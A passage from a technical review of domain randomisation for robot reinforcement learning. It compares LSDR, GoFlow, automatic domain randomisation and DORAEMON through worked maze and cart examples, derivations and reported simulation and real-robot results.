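At β = 0.5, LSDR draws the sealed room 13% of the time. Lowering β reduces this waste, but also reduces practice on environments the policy has not yet solved.

Suppose we add a fifth maze, a winding corridor that a good policy could master but where the current policy always fails. Its return is zero, the same as the sealed room's. If the prior gives the two mazes equal probability, so does every formula in the table, whatever the value of β. Only further practice could distinguish them, by raising the success rate in the winding corridor but not in the sealed room. Giving the policy a chance to practise in the winding corridor therefore also means wasting draws on the sealed room.

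The share of draws that LSDR spends on impossible environments depends on the prior. If nine environments in ten were impossible and the policy had already mastered the tenth, LSDR with β = 0.5 and returns between 0 and 1 would still spend 75% of its draws on the impossible ones. A narrower prior would reduce that share, but any environment that p leaves out has a weight of zero, so LSDR never measures the return there and its objective doesn't reward including it. This gives whoever sets the prior a reason to err on the wide side.

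### How β becomes a cut-off

The formulas so far are written for returns between 0 and 1, but robot returns come on very different scales. A successful run with the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has a return of at least 2,500, so adding 0.5 would make little difference. Mozifian and colleagues therefore standardise the returns by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. A typical environment then scores about zero, and one with low returns scores below zero.

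Standardising the return changes the solution as well as the scale, though this is derived here from the published formula and is not a reported finding. With J̃(z) as the standardised return, the weight of an environment becomes p(z)(J̃(z) + β), which is negative whenever J̃(z) is below −β. A negative weight multiplied by log q(z) grows without limit as q(z) approaches zero, so the objective has no maximum and the simple formula for q fails. Training keeps pushing the environment's probability down. Le Roux and colleagues warn of the same effect in language models, where driving the probability of a single bad answer to zero can raise the objective indefinitely.

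Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, worked out where such training ends up. Their problem was a language model learning from answers that an older model had written, but the objective has the same form as LSDR's, with a constant that plays the role of −β. For a softmax distribution and standardised returns that average zero over the prior, their theorem becomes

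q(z) = max(w(z) − τ, 0) / β,

where τ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. If no weight is negative, τ is zero and the earlier formula returns. Otherwise, every environment whose weight is below τ loses all its probability.

The four success rates have a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.384, so the standardised returns are 1.43, 0.39, −0.65 and −1.17. With the policy fixed, the distribution settles as follows:

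| β | Empty room | Short corridor | Long corridor | Sealed room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

β now decides which environments stay in training at all. At 1.0 the result is close to ideal, since only the impossible maze has gone. At 0.5 the designer has also thrown out the long corridor, where the policy succeeds a fifth of the time and has the most left to learn among the solvable mazes. The threshold −β is only approximate, because τ makes the true cut-off somewhat stricter. The long corridor's weight turns positive once β passes 0.65, but the corridor stays out until β reaches about 0.78.

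Any β between roughly 0.78 and 1.17 removes the sealed maze and nothing else, but an engineer would have to know which maze was sealed to calculate that range. Mozifian and colleagues chose β by trying several values. Curtis, Li and colleagues (2025) tried five values from 0.1 to 2.0 when they used LSDR as a comparison in *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills*. In the maze example, a β of 0.1 leads to total collapse and a β of 2.0 keeps every maze.

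The theorem also shows why the penalty is essential once returns are standardised. Without it, the weights sum to zero, and all the probability goes to the environment with the largest weight, or is shared among those tied for it. In the mazes this happens even with a small penalty, at any β up to 0.26. Arnal and colleagues saw the transition in a test with 100 options: many remained while the constant was below the average reward, but only one remained once it reached the average. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems. Training failed in all seven runs with the constant set exactly at the average, and lowering it by 0.1 made training stable. Because that experiment concerned answers rather than environments, it supports the mechanism but cannot show which β a robot designer needs.

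### A cut-off that moves with the policy

Standardised returns measure each environment against the average, so an environment's standardised return can fall while its own return stays the same. Suppose the policy masters the short corridor but makes no progress in the long one. The average success rate rises from 0.45 to 0.55, and the long corridor's standardised return falls from −0.65 to −0.77. At β = 1, its probability drops from 7% to 4%, so the policy still gets some practice there. If the policy goes on to master the long corridor, the three solvable mazes each get a third of the probability and the sealed room gets none. This is the outcome LSDR aims for, and reaching it doesn't require labelling the impossible maze.

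At β = 0.5 the policy never trains in the long corridor, which can re-enter training only if skills from the short corridor carry over. LSDR would detect this, since it still measures returns across the whole prior, but by this calculation the policy would have to succeed nearly 60% of the time in the long corridor without training there. Recovery could also be slow, because an environment's logit keeps falling while it is below the cut-off. The longer the environment has been excluded, the more its logit has to rise.

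A relative cut-off can also be too lenient. In the prior where nine environments in ten are impossible and the policy has mastered the rest, the average return is so low that the impossible environments have a standardised return of only −0.33. With β = 0.5, they stay above the cut-off and receive 30% of the draws, down from 75% without standardisation. β therefore removes impossible environments reliably only when they are unusual within the prior.

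The cut-off comes from combining standardised returns with measurements from the prior. If the measured environments are sampled from q instead, the first term is the expected return. Subtracting the same average from every return then lowers that term by the same amount for every q, so the optimum does not change. No environment reaches zero probability, although dividing by the standard deviation still changes the penalty's strength.

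### A fixed prior and a limit on each step

Many methods instead use a KL divergence to keep the new distribution close to the one from the previous update. The formulas look alike, but limiting the size of each step does not prevent collapse.

The multiplicative rule that collapsed in the earlier maze example shows why. Each of its steps is the exact solution to maximising

E_q[score(z)] − D(q‖q_old),

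where q_old is the previous distribution. The designer was paying a penalty for change at every step, yet the empty room still reached 98.2% after ten steps, and it would reach 99.97% after twenty. Each step starts from wherever the last one ended, so the designer pays for the distance it has just moved and never for the total distance from where it began.

If a fixed prior p(z) replaces q_old, the solution stays at p(z)exp(J(z)/β) however many times the designer solves the problem, as long as the returns stay the same. With β = 0.1, this is exactly the distribution that the multiplicative rule reached after ten steps. More generally, a fixed prior with weight β gives the distribution that the multiplicative rule reaches after 1/β steps. With β = 0.5, that is two steps, which puts 56% of the probability on the empty room.

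LSDR's penalty would also fail if the prior moved. Suppose the designer used the latest q as the new prior after each round, with returns between 0 and 1 and β = 0.5. Every round would then multiply each probability by J + 0.5. The empty room's share would rise from 39% after one round to 96% after ten, whereas the original prior would hold it at 39%. Arnal and colleagues prove that repeatedly resetting the prior in this way concentrates the distribution exponentially fast on options with equal rewards. That can be the goal for a model choosing answers, which needs only the best one, but a designer choosing practice environments would lose coverage.

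Step limits are still useful because the policy may not have time to adapt if the training distribution changes too quickly, and a few misleading measurements can move the designer a long way. Tiboni and colleagues cap the divergence between successive distributions for this reason, in a method that widens the range as the policy succeeds. Curtis and colleagues combine both kinds of term in one objective, with separate weights on the training distribution's entropy and its divergence from the previous distribution. A larger weight on divergence made their neural-network designer more stable but slowed learning. They describe LSDR as having a fixed target and no term for divergence from the previous distribution, so only its learning rate and the number of updates per round limit how far ten noisy returns can move it.

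## What the penalty achieved in simulated robots

Mozifian and colleagues tested LSDR in 2019 on two standard simulated robots that move in a vertical plane, the one-legged hopper and the two-legged half-cheetah. They varied torso size, body density, foot friction and joint damping (how strongly a joint resists motion). In the main experiments they varied one parameter at a time and left the others at their defaults. The uniform prior included impossible values, such as a negative torso size.

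### Two collapses

Without the KL penalty, the learned distribution collapsed in a run on the hopper's torso size. The collapse already mentioned, also in a run on torso size, is why LSDR measures returns in environments drawn from the prior and not from q.

They blame the second collapse on missing measurements. This is plausible, but measuring under q also changes the objective. In the maze example, that changed objective strongly favoured the empty room at a small β, even with perfect measurements. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

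### The ranges that LSDR learned

With both safeguards in place, the distributions settled after about 1,500 of the 3,000 training rounds. To summarise each one, Mozifian and colleagues fitted a uniform range to it:

| Robot | Parameter | Prior | Learned range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Torso size | −0.1 to 0.2 | 0.0015 to 0.09 |
| Hopper | Density | 10 to 5,000 | 400 to 4,000 |
| Hopper | Friction | −3 to 10 | −3 to 3 |
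| Hopper | Joint damping | −10 to 30 | −1 to 26 |
| Half-cheetah | Torso size | −0.1 to 2.0 | 0.055 to 0.52 |
| Half-cheetah | Density | 10 to 5,000 | 285 to 2,420 |
| Half-cheetah | Friction | −3 to 10 | 0.65 to 4.39 |
| Half-cheetah | Joint damping | −10 to 30 | −1.65 to 12.9 |

Across seven runs of the hopper's torso experiment, the lower end of the learned range averaged 0.0009 (standard deviation 0.0016) and the upper end averaged 0.0928 (standard deviation 0.0034). Each of the 100 bins is 0.003 wide, so the runs agreed to within about one bin. The hopper's learned ranges also closely matched the settings in which an ordinary policy, trained from scratch, could learn to hop. This is the best evidence that LSDR can find the solvable part of a prior without anyone labelling it.

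On both robots, the policies trained with LSDR performed better than those trained on the uniform prior when tested in environments drawn uniformly from the whole prior. This was true both before and after each policy was fine-tuned in those environments. The results varied a good deal between runs, partly because some of the test environments were impossible for any policy.

For the hopper with several parameters varying at once, they also trained a separate policy for every point on a grid of settings. This took 4 billion simulation steps (about 1,000 policies at 4 million steps each). LSDR trained one policy in 12 million steps. That policy did worse than the separately trained ones but clearly better than a policy trained on the uniform prior.

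The 12 million steps come from 3,000 rounds of 4,000 steps, so they exclude the runs that measure returns under the prior. The torso experiment used ten of these runs per round. If each lasts up to 1,000 steps, as in the standard versions of these tasks, they could add up to 30 million steps. The total would still be about 1% of the simulation the grid would need, but nobody would train a thousand policies in practice. Uniform randomisation is a more realistic alternative. It needs no measurement runs, so with the same amount of simulation its policy could have trained up to three and a half times as long.

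### Training on the worst runs

LSDR favours environments with high returns, which early in training are mostly the easy ones. To offset this, Mozifian and colleagues combined it with *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016), which updates a policy only on its worst runs. In the EPOpt experiments, hopper policies trained with a single torso mass fell over when the mass changed slightly. A policy trained on a range of masses, using only the worst 10% of its runs, succeeded at almost every mass tested. EPOpt starts by using all the runs, because a policy that learns only from its worst runs at first may never find a good way to move.

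In the combined version, Mozifian and colleagues drew 100 environments from q in each round, ran the policy once in each, and updated it on the ten runs with the lowest returns. The learned range for the hopper's torso widened to between about 0 and 0.14. A likely reason is that practice on the worst runs raised returns at the edges of the range, so updates to q were less likely to exclude them. This also suggests that the earlier limit of 0.09 came from the training method rather than the robot, so some torsos that LSDR had treated as unsolvable were probably solvable.

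The policy also learned faster with LSDR than with uniform randomisation when both used the worst-run method. With LSDR, it passed a return of 3,000 in about half as many rounds, and its results varied less. The test covered torso sizes from 0.01 to 0.09, so it doesn't show how well the policy performed in the newly added part of the range.

Choosing the worst runs is risky when impossible environments are common, because the worst runs tend to come from them. A third of the torso prior is below zero. If the hopper usually fails there, it would learn nothing from most of the ten selected runs until q excluded those settings. Uniform randomisation never excludes them, which may help explain why it was slower.

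### Rewarding is not the same as physically possible

Three of the eight learned ranges still contain impossible values. No real surface has negative friction, and no unpowered joint has negative damping, which would speed up a moving joint instead of slowing it down. LSDR kept these settings because it measures only reward, and the policy earned reward in them.

The friction result may simply reflect how the simulator handles contact. According to its documentation, MuJoCo, the physics simulator used for both robots, normally applies the larger of the two friction values when two surfaces touch. If the floor had the usual default friction of 1, every foot setting from −3 to 1 would produce the same contact, so two-thirds of the hopper's learned friction range would be a single environment.

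A wide learned range can therefore overstate coverage. An engineer who knows that friction can't be negative should set the prior's lower bound at zero, since LSDR will not learn this limit from returns. Other simulator quirks are harder to spot in advance, and LSDR will favour them if they make the task easier.

### Why one box or bell curve is not enough

In the experiments that varied several parameters together, LSDR learned a Gaussian distribution. Other methods learn a separate range for each parameter, so together the ranges form a box. Neither shape works well when parameters trade off against each other, for example when a robot can carry a heavy torso only if its hands are light.

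Suppose each parameter runs from 0 to 1, and the robot can walk whenever the values add up to at most 1. With two parameters, the solvable region is a triangle that fills half the square. The largest box inside the triangle covers half of it, and the smallest box containing the triangle is the whole square, half of which is unsolvable. With four parameters, the solvable region fills about 4% of the full range, and the largest box inside it covers only 9% of that region. The engineer would have to give up most of the solvable environments or accept a distribution in which 96% of environments are unsolvable.

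A Gaussian can tilt to follow a straight trade-off between parameters, but its contours are always ellipses, so it fits poorly if the region has corners, bends or separate parts.

Curtis and colleagues presented a more flexible alternative, GoFlow, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. GoFlow represents q with a normalising flow, a neural network that turns a simple distribution into a complicated one. The flow draws a random number x from, say, a uniform distribution and passes it through an invertible function to get the parameter z. Where the function squeezes values together, the density rises, and where it spreads them apart, the density falls. For one parameter,

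q(z) = u(x) · |dx/dz|,

where u is the density of the simple distribution. If the function squeezes the numbers from 0 to 0.5 into the interval from 0.4 to 0.5, that tenth of the parameter's range receives half the probability, and the density there is 5. With several parameters, a determinant replaces the derivative, and the function can bend the distribution around corners or concentrate it in several places. The program can still calculate the density at any point, which it needs in order to compute the entropy.

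GoFlow maximises the expected return under q plus the entropy bonus, minus the penalty for large steps. Without the step penalty, this would be the second objective in the maze table rather than LSDR's.

Like LSDR, GoFlow guards against collapse by measuring returns in environments drawn uniformly from the whole range. It then multiplies each return by q(z)/p(z), a step LSDR doesn't take, which makes the estimate of the return under q unbiased but noisy. If q concentrates on 1% of the range, only about one uniform draw in 100 lands there, and its return is multiplied by about 100.

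### How GoFlow compared with other methods

Curtis and colleagues used six simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, moving a four-legged "ant", flying a quadcopter, making a robot dog walk, making a humanoid walk, and fitting a gear onto a shaft. The parameter ranges were very wide, with the dog's body mass going from 0 to 200 and the masses of the humanoid's torso, head and hands each going from almost 0 to 25 or 30.

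After training, they drew 4,096 environments uniformly from each range and measured the share in which the policy's return exceeded a threshold. They call this share "coverage", but the table lists it as the percentage solved because it measures the policy, not the training distribution. The last column gives the better result from two methods that widen the range as the policy succeeds.

| Task | GoFlow | LSDR | Uniform range | One fixed setting | Widening methods |
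|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on cart | 13.8 | 10.3 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Ant | 5.6 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Quadcopter | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Robot dog | 27.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 7.0 |
| Humanoid | 27.4 | 17.6 | 19.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Gear | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

GoFlow had the highest average on every task, but its lead over the runner-up exceeded two standard errors only for the pole and the robot dog. On the humanoid, the standard errors were 7.6 points for GoFlow and 4.4 for uniform randomisation, so a lead of 7.9 points could easily be chance. LSDR solved more than uniform randomisation only on the pole and the quadcopter, which makes the 2019 results look less general than they first appeared.

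The tasks also suited GoFlow. Curtis and colleagues chose large ranges in which little was solvable, and found that GoFlow's advantage was greatest where the easier region was off-centre or irregular. As they widened the ant's range, the other methods' performance fell much faster than GoFlow's. The benefit should be smaller for an engineer whose range is narrower and mostly solvable.

The low percentages are hard to judge because nobody knows how much of each range is solvable. A policy that solves 1% of the quadcopter's range might be solving nearly all of what is solvable or only a small part of it.

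On three tasks, GoFlow did worse than other methods in the most difficult environments. Curtis and colleagues also averaged the lowest tenth of returns. On this measure, GoFlow led on the pole, the quadcopter and the gear. It scored −2.8 on the robot dog, compared with 0.1 for uniform randomisation, 198 on the ant, compared with 368 for LSDR, and 377 on the humanoid, compared with 657 for uniform randomisation.

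We would expect this from GoFlow's objective, which moves training away from environments with low returns. The loss doesn't matter if those environments are unsolvable, but it matters a great deal if they are solvable and one of them resembles the real robot. In that case, the percentage solved wouldn't show the problem. *Physical AI* sensibly recommends reporting results for groups of conditions as well as the overall average.

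### Gears on a real robot

Curtis and colleagues also tried the gear policies on a real robot arm. For each method, the arm picked up a gear and tried to insert it ten times, while the researchers shifted its grip at random by up to a centimetre in either direction. The policy trained with GoFlow succeeded nine times. Uniform randomisation succeeded six times, LSDR and the two widening methods five times each, and the policy trained with one fixed setting three times.

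This is encouraging but weak evidence, because each method had only ten trials. If the two policies were equally good and succeeded 15 times between them, the chance of a split at least this favourable to GoFlow would be about 15% by Fisher's exact test.

The test also casts doubt on the simulated scores, because uniform randomisation and LSDR both solved 0.0% of the simulated gear range, yet their policies inserted the real gear at least half the time. One reason may be that the simulated grip varied by up to five centimetres in each of two directions, as well as in angle. A policy can fail across most of that range and still handle the small errors that a real arm makes. If so, the simulated percentages are of little use for choosing a method when the real errors are small.

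Curtis and colleagues also used the learned distribution q after training, giving a planner its density to show where each skill had enough practice to be trusted. Before inserting a gear, the planner checked whether the gear's estimated position probably lay in a region where q was dense and the predicted return was high. It inserted the large, nearby gear immediately, but moved the camera closer to the other two before inserting them. The closer view didn't show how far those gears had rotated, but q was spread over all rotations, so the planner went ahead. Someone has to tune the check's thresholds for each task.

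### What GoFlow leaves unanswered

Tiboni and colleagues, whose own method did better than LSDR on a box-pushing robot arm, object that LSDR requires users to supply the prior, choose β for each task and take measurements across the whole prior. They also found that LSDR's Gaussians stopped widening at intermediate entropy, as expected from the maximum-likelihood fit.

GoFlow addresses only the objection about shape. Its flow can fit an irregular region, and the entropy bonus lets it spread evenly over the full range if the policy succeeds everywhere. The engineer still has to set that range by hand.

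GoFlow needs more tuning than LSDR because it has two weights. For each task, Curtis and colleagues tried five values of the entropy weight, kept the best, and then tried five values of the weight on changes between steps. Each trial used a single random seed, so some of the chosen values may have scored best by chance. An engineer with a new robot would have to repeat the search, and the results don't account for those extra training runs.

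GoFlow also still measures returns over the whole range. Tiboni and colleagues argue that the number of runs this takes grows exponentially with the number of varied parameters. That is a fair description of finding where returns are high, since splitting each of 17 parameters in half already gives 131,072 regions. It is too strong for estimating the average return, because the error depends on the number of runs and the spread of their returns, however many parameters vary. In their own simulated comparison, Tiboni and colleagues gave LSDR 20 measurement runs per parameter, or 260 for a walking robot with 13 varied parameters.

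A later method deals with both noisy updates and implausible physics. Boitel and Zhang (2026), in *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, trained heating controllers with a flow over 25 parameters of a building and its heat pump. They draw candidate buildings uniformly and improve each one with a few gradient steps. Each candidate z then receives the score

J(z) − λ₁ · C(z) − λ₂ · log q(z),

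where C(z) is a cost for implausible physics and the last term favours buildings that the flow rarely generates. They weight the candidates by the exponential of their scores and fit the flow to them by maximum likelihood, which gives a steadier update than following a noisy gradient. The cost C(z) supplies what LSDR lacked with negative friction, a reason to reject an environment even if the policy does well there.

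In a simulated building that differed from the standard one, the resulting controller cost 60% less than a fixed thermostat setting and 51% less than a controller trained only on the standard building. In the standard building, it cost 8.7% more than the controller trained only there. Boitel and Zhang did not compare it with any other form of randomisation, so their results can't show how much the flow or the plausibility cost contributed.

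The penalty applies to impossible heat pumps, but also to buildings where a fixed thermostat setting leaves people uncomfortable. Some of those buildings may be uncontrollable, but a better controller could succeed in others, and the penalty steers training away from both kinds of building.

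## Widening the range only while the policy succeeds

LSDR and GoFlow both weigh the policy's return against the spread of the training distribution. These quantities have no common unit, so someone has to choose their relative weight for every new robot. Other methods avoid this by widening the distribution as far as possible while the policy still succeeds often enough. The engineer then chooses a minimum success rate instead of a penalty weight, and a success rate of 50% is much easier to interpret than a β of 0.5.

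This approach also weakens the bias towards easy environments. LSDR tends to give more probability to environments with higher returns, however well the policy is doing overall. In a widening method, favouring easy environments has no benefit while the policy is well above the required success rate, so any improvement in the policy allows more variety.

### Testing at the edges

OpenAI developed automatic domain randomisation to train a robot hand that could manipulate a Rubik's cube. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, gave every simulator parameter its own uniform range, which began as a single value calibrated to the real robot. Ordinary training draws all the parameters from their current ranges. In between, the program tests the edges:

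1. Pick a parameter and one end of its range at random. Fix the parameter at that end and draw the others from their current ranges.
2. Run the policy and store the result with earlier results for the same end.
3. Once there are enough results, average them. If the average is above an upper threshold, move that end outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, move the end inwards.

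Testing at the edges is stricter than testing across the whole range. In the earlier example, a robot can walk whenever two parameters add up to at most 1. Suppose both ranges start at zero, only their upper ends can move, and an end moves outwards while more than half of its tests succeed. Even with a perfect policy, the ranges stop growing when both upper ends reach 2/3. Half of the tests at either edge then fail, but only one in eight environments within the ranges is unsolvable. The ranges cover 78% of the solvable region.

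Akkaya and colleagues measured the effect on a simpler task, in which the hand turns a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ends after 50 successes, or earlier if the hand drops the block or runs out of time. The table gives the average logarithm of the training ranges' widths, so an increase of 0.69 means the ranges have doubled on average.

| Training ranges | Width | Mean successes in simulation | Mean successes on the real hand |
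|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | at most −0.35 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, small | −0.88 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | −0.14 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, extra large | 0.31 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, largest | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the hand-set ranges and the large automatic ones, because both policies trained for almost 14 days with the same settings. They did about equally well in simulation, but the policy trained with automatic ranges had nearly five times as many successes on the real hand. But each policy had only ten real trials, and nobody had retuned the hand-set ranges after changes to the hardware. In the rest of the table, the effect of wider ranges can't be separated from that of longer training, because the small, medium and large policies are snapshots of a single run, and the two widest come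 from longer runs on more computers.

Another experiment shows that gradual widening helps in itself. Akkaya and colleagues trained new policies from scratch on four fixed ranges that the automatic method had found. All four learned more slowly than a policy whose ranges grew during training, and learning was slower on wider fixed ranges. The researchers suspect that if the task is hard enough and the range wide enough, a policy trained from scratch would never learn, because it would succeed too rarely to get a useful signal.

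Robotics researchers still use the method in 2026, often in looser forms. *ADEPT* (Lee, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trained robot arms with multi-fingered hands to pick up and turn simple objects, and raised gravity from zero to normal strength as the policies improved. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) widens the ranges of sensor noise, delays and physics in a cube-turning task. *LUCID* (2026) runs many simulations in parallel, each with a difficulty level from 0 to 10 that rises after a success and falls after a failure. The average level controls the randomisation in all of them. If the steps up and down are equal, the average stops moving when half of the attempts succeed, so the rule has a built-in target success rate of 50%.

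Tiboni and colleagues point out that the edge tests scale poorly. A robot with 17 varied parameters has 34 edges to test, and each test informs a decision about only one of them. They add that OpenAI's version spent about half of the training time on runs with a parameter fixed at an edge, which skews the policy's practice towards extreme values.

### Entropy above a success floor

Tiboni and colleagues instead use every training run to adjust every parameter. Their method, DORAEMON (short for domain randomisation via entropy maximisation), needs a rule that marks each run as a success or a failure. The rule might require the return to pass a threshold, or a box to end up within three centimetres of its target. DORAEMON then chooses the next training distribution by solving

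maximise H(q_new), subject to G(q_new) ≥ s and D(q_new‖q_old) ≤ ε.

H is the entropy, and G is the current policy's average success rate when environments come from q_new. The success floor s is the lowest acceptable value of G (Tiboni and colleagues write α), and ε limits how far the distribution can move in one update. Each round goes as follows:

1. Draw environments from the current distribution, run the policy in them and mark each run as a success or a failure.
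2. Update the policy on these runs.
3. If the success rate meets the floor, move to the distribution with the highest entropy that is within the step limit and should still meet the floor.
4. If the success rate is below the floor, find the distribution within the step limit that should have the highest success rate. If that one meets the floor, use it as the starting point for step 3. Otherwise adopt it and begin the next round.

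The third and fourth steps need success rates for distributions that the policy has never trained on. DORAEMON estimates them from the runs it already has by importance weighting, which multiplies each success by the ratio of the environment's new probability to its old one:

G(q_new) ≈ (1/K) Σ [q_new(z_k) / q_old(z_k)] · success_k,

where K is the number of runs and success_k is 1 or 0.

In the four-maze example, suppose the designer has sampled 40 empty rooms, 30 short corridors, 20 long corridors and 10 sealed rooms, and the policy has reached the goal 40, 18, 4 and 0 times, a success rate of 62%. To estimate the success rate under the uniform distribution, the designer multiplies the 40 successes by 0.25/0.40, the 18 by 0.25/0.30 and the 4 by 0.25/0.20. This gives 25, 15 and 5, for an estimated success rate of 45%. With a floor of 0.5, the designer would reject the uniform distribution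 without running any more mazes.

Like GoFlow's weighted returns, these estimates can be noisy, but the step limit keeps the ratios moderate. Tiboni and colleagues still found that the estimate could be too high, causing the success rate to fall below the floor after an update, so they added the fallback in step 4.

The policy also gets less information than in LSDR, where it receives the simulator parameters as an input. A real robot has no direct access to parameters such as friction, so Tiboni and colleagues instead give the policy its five most recent observations and actions. From these it can infer, for example, that a box is heavier on one side. Only the network that estimates returns during training receives the true parameters.

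q uses a separate Beta distribution for each parameter. A Beta distribution covers a bounded range and can be narrowly peaked or completely flat, so unlike LSDR's Gaussian, it can spread evenly over the range if the policy succeeds often enough.

### How the floor sets the penalty

Suppose the policy is fixed and q can take any shape. To maximise entropy subject to the floor, attach a multiplier η to the constraint and maximise H(q) + η(G(q) − s). Setting the derivative with respect to every q(z) equal gives

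q(z) ∝ exp(η · r(z)).

Klink, D'Eramo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Benefit of Optimal Transport for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, state the general version, p(z)exp(ηJ(z)), for a distribution that stays as close as possible to p while meeting a floor on the expected return. This is the same exponential formula that came from penalising D(q‖p), with η in place of 1/β. For a fixed policy, then, a success floor and a KL penalty can produce identical distributions, and the floor simply determines which β to use. For the mazes, the results are:

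| Success floor s | Equivalent β | Empty room | Short corridor | Long corridor | Sealed room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 or less | infinite | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.99 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The two approaches differ once the policy learns, because the floor stays fixed while the equivalent β changes. Suppose the policy masters both corridors. With a floor of 0.9, each solvable maze gets 30% of the draws and the sealed room gets 10%. If β had stayed at 0.24, the sealed room would get about half a percent.

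A success floor of 0.9 therefore allows a failure rate of up to 0.1. While the corridors are hard, the policy's failures there use up most of this allowance. Once the policy has mastered them, the designer can add entropy only by using the allowance on the sealed room. The designer has no information that the room is sealed, so it treats the room as the next environment to try.

### A cart on a slope

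Tiboni and colleagues illustrate the method with a motorised cart on a frictionless slope. The only parameter is the slope's angle, which ranges from −90 to 90 degrees. The policy has to hold the cart near the middle without being told the angle. This is impossible when gravity pulls the cart down the slope harder than the motor can push, which happens at angles steeper than arcsin(maximum force / weight). If the motor's maximum force is half the cart's weight, the limit is 30 degrees.

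Suppose the policy has mastered every slope up to this limit, and the training distribution is uniform between −w and w degrees. When w is above 30, the success rate is 30/w, so a floor of s lets the range widen until w = 30/s. A floor of 0.9 stops it at about ±33 degrees, just past what the cart can manage. With a floor of 0.5, it can reach ±60 degrees, where half of the training is on slopes the cart can't climb. A floor of one third or less lets the range reach ±90 degrees.

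If q could take any shape, it would cover every slope up to the vertical. With a floor of 0.5, q has the highest entropy when it spreads half of its probability evenly over the solvable slopes and the other half evenly over the rest. The stopping points in the previous paragraph therefore depend on q being uniform as much as on the floor.

Tiboni and colleagues ran this example with Beta distributions. Lower floors exposed the policies to more impossible slopes, but with every floor tested, the policies learned to balance the cart on all the solvable slopes. The result is encouraging for a problem with one parameter, where the solvable region is a single interval around the starting point.

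### Moving towards a known target

Much of DORAEMON comes from self-paced learning, which began as a way to order the examples for an ordinary prediction model. The original version trains only on examples where the model's error is below a threshold, and gradually raises the threshold to include harder ones (Klink, Abdulsamad and colleagues, 2021, *A Probabilistic Interpretation of Self-Paced Learning with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*).

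In the reinforcement-learning version, the engineer specifies a target distribution μ(z) of tasks that the policy must eventually handle. Klink, D'Eramo and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning*, maximise

E_q[J(z)] − β · D(q‖μ),

with a limit on each step. They leave β at zero for the first rounds, so that the distribution can move to tasks where the policy already does well. After that they set β so that the penalty is a constant fraction of the average return, which pulls the distribution towards the target as the policy improves. Researchers are still developing the idea, and *Self Paced Gaussian Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also combines a target distribution with a step limit.

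This works well when the target is known, for example when a robot arm must reach a particular set of positions. Tiboni and colleagues argue that robot simulation is different because nobody knows the real robot's parameters. If the target is uniform over a bounded range, though, the penalty again amounts to rewarding entropy, so both methods move toward the same distribution.

An average floor also has a weakness, which Klink and colleagues demonstrated in a 2023 paper. A distribution can meet the floor by mixing very easy and very hard tasks. Suppose the policy's success rates on an easy, a medium and a hard task are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the target gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98. With a floor of 0.5, the formula μ(z)exp(ηJ(z)) gives the easy and hard tasks 48% each and the medium task 5%. The policy would then mostly practise tasks it always completes or always fails.

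DORAEMON avoids this split in the mazes because it has no target that favours hard tasks. With q(z) ∝ exp(η · r(z)), a medium task never gets less probability than a hard one. Klink and colleagues propose a stricter remedy, which requires every task in the training distribution, not just the average, to meet the floor. That would exclude the sealed room, but with a floor of 0.5 it would also exclude the long corridor until practice on other tasks had raised the policy's success rate there from 20% to 50%.

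### Six simulated tasks and a robot arm

Tiboni and colleagues compared DORAEMON with LSDR, automatic domain randomisation, a fixed wide range and a single fixed setting. They used six simulated tasks: two versions of balancing a pole on a cart, the hopper, the half-cheetah, a two-legged walker and a swimmer. They varied between 2 and 13 parameters and trained ten policies per method on each task. They counted a run as a success if its return was at least about 80% of what a policy could achieve with the default physics.

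Methods were compared by their success rate over the whole range, with every setting equally likely. DORAEMON reached a higher rate, or reached it sooner, on all six tasks, though its performance later declined on the walker and the swimmer. It also beat the fixed wide range on tasks where its own distribution eventually became almost as wide, which is consistent with OpenAI's finding that gradual widening helps.

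DORAEMON still needed tuning. Tiboni and colleagues tuned its step limit for each task, as they did LSDR's penalty weight and the step size in automatic domain randomisation, but left the success floor at 0.5 throughout. From each run, they also kept the policy that performed best in tests over the whole range. These tests require extra runs, although updating DORAEMON's distribution does not, and someone has to define the range.

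For a test on a real robot, they trained a seven-jointed arm to push a box whose centre of mass was hidden from the policy. The simulation varied 17 parameters, including the box's mass and the friction in every joint. They then tested each method's ten policies on the real arm in three set-ups, which differed in the position of steel bolts inside the box and in the table's surface. A run succeeded if the box ended within three centimetres of the target.

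| Method | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Mean final distance on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORAEMON | 66.6% | 60% | 2.7 cm |
| LSDR | 37.8% | 46.7% | 7.4 cm |
| Automatic domain randomisation | 30.5% | 26.7% | 4.2 cm |
| One fixed setting | 15.1% | 13.3% | 8.1 cm |
| Fixed wide range | 0.02% | 0% | 23.3 cm |

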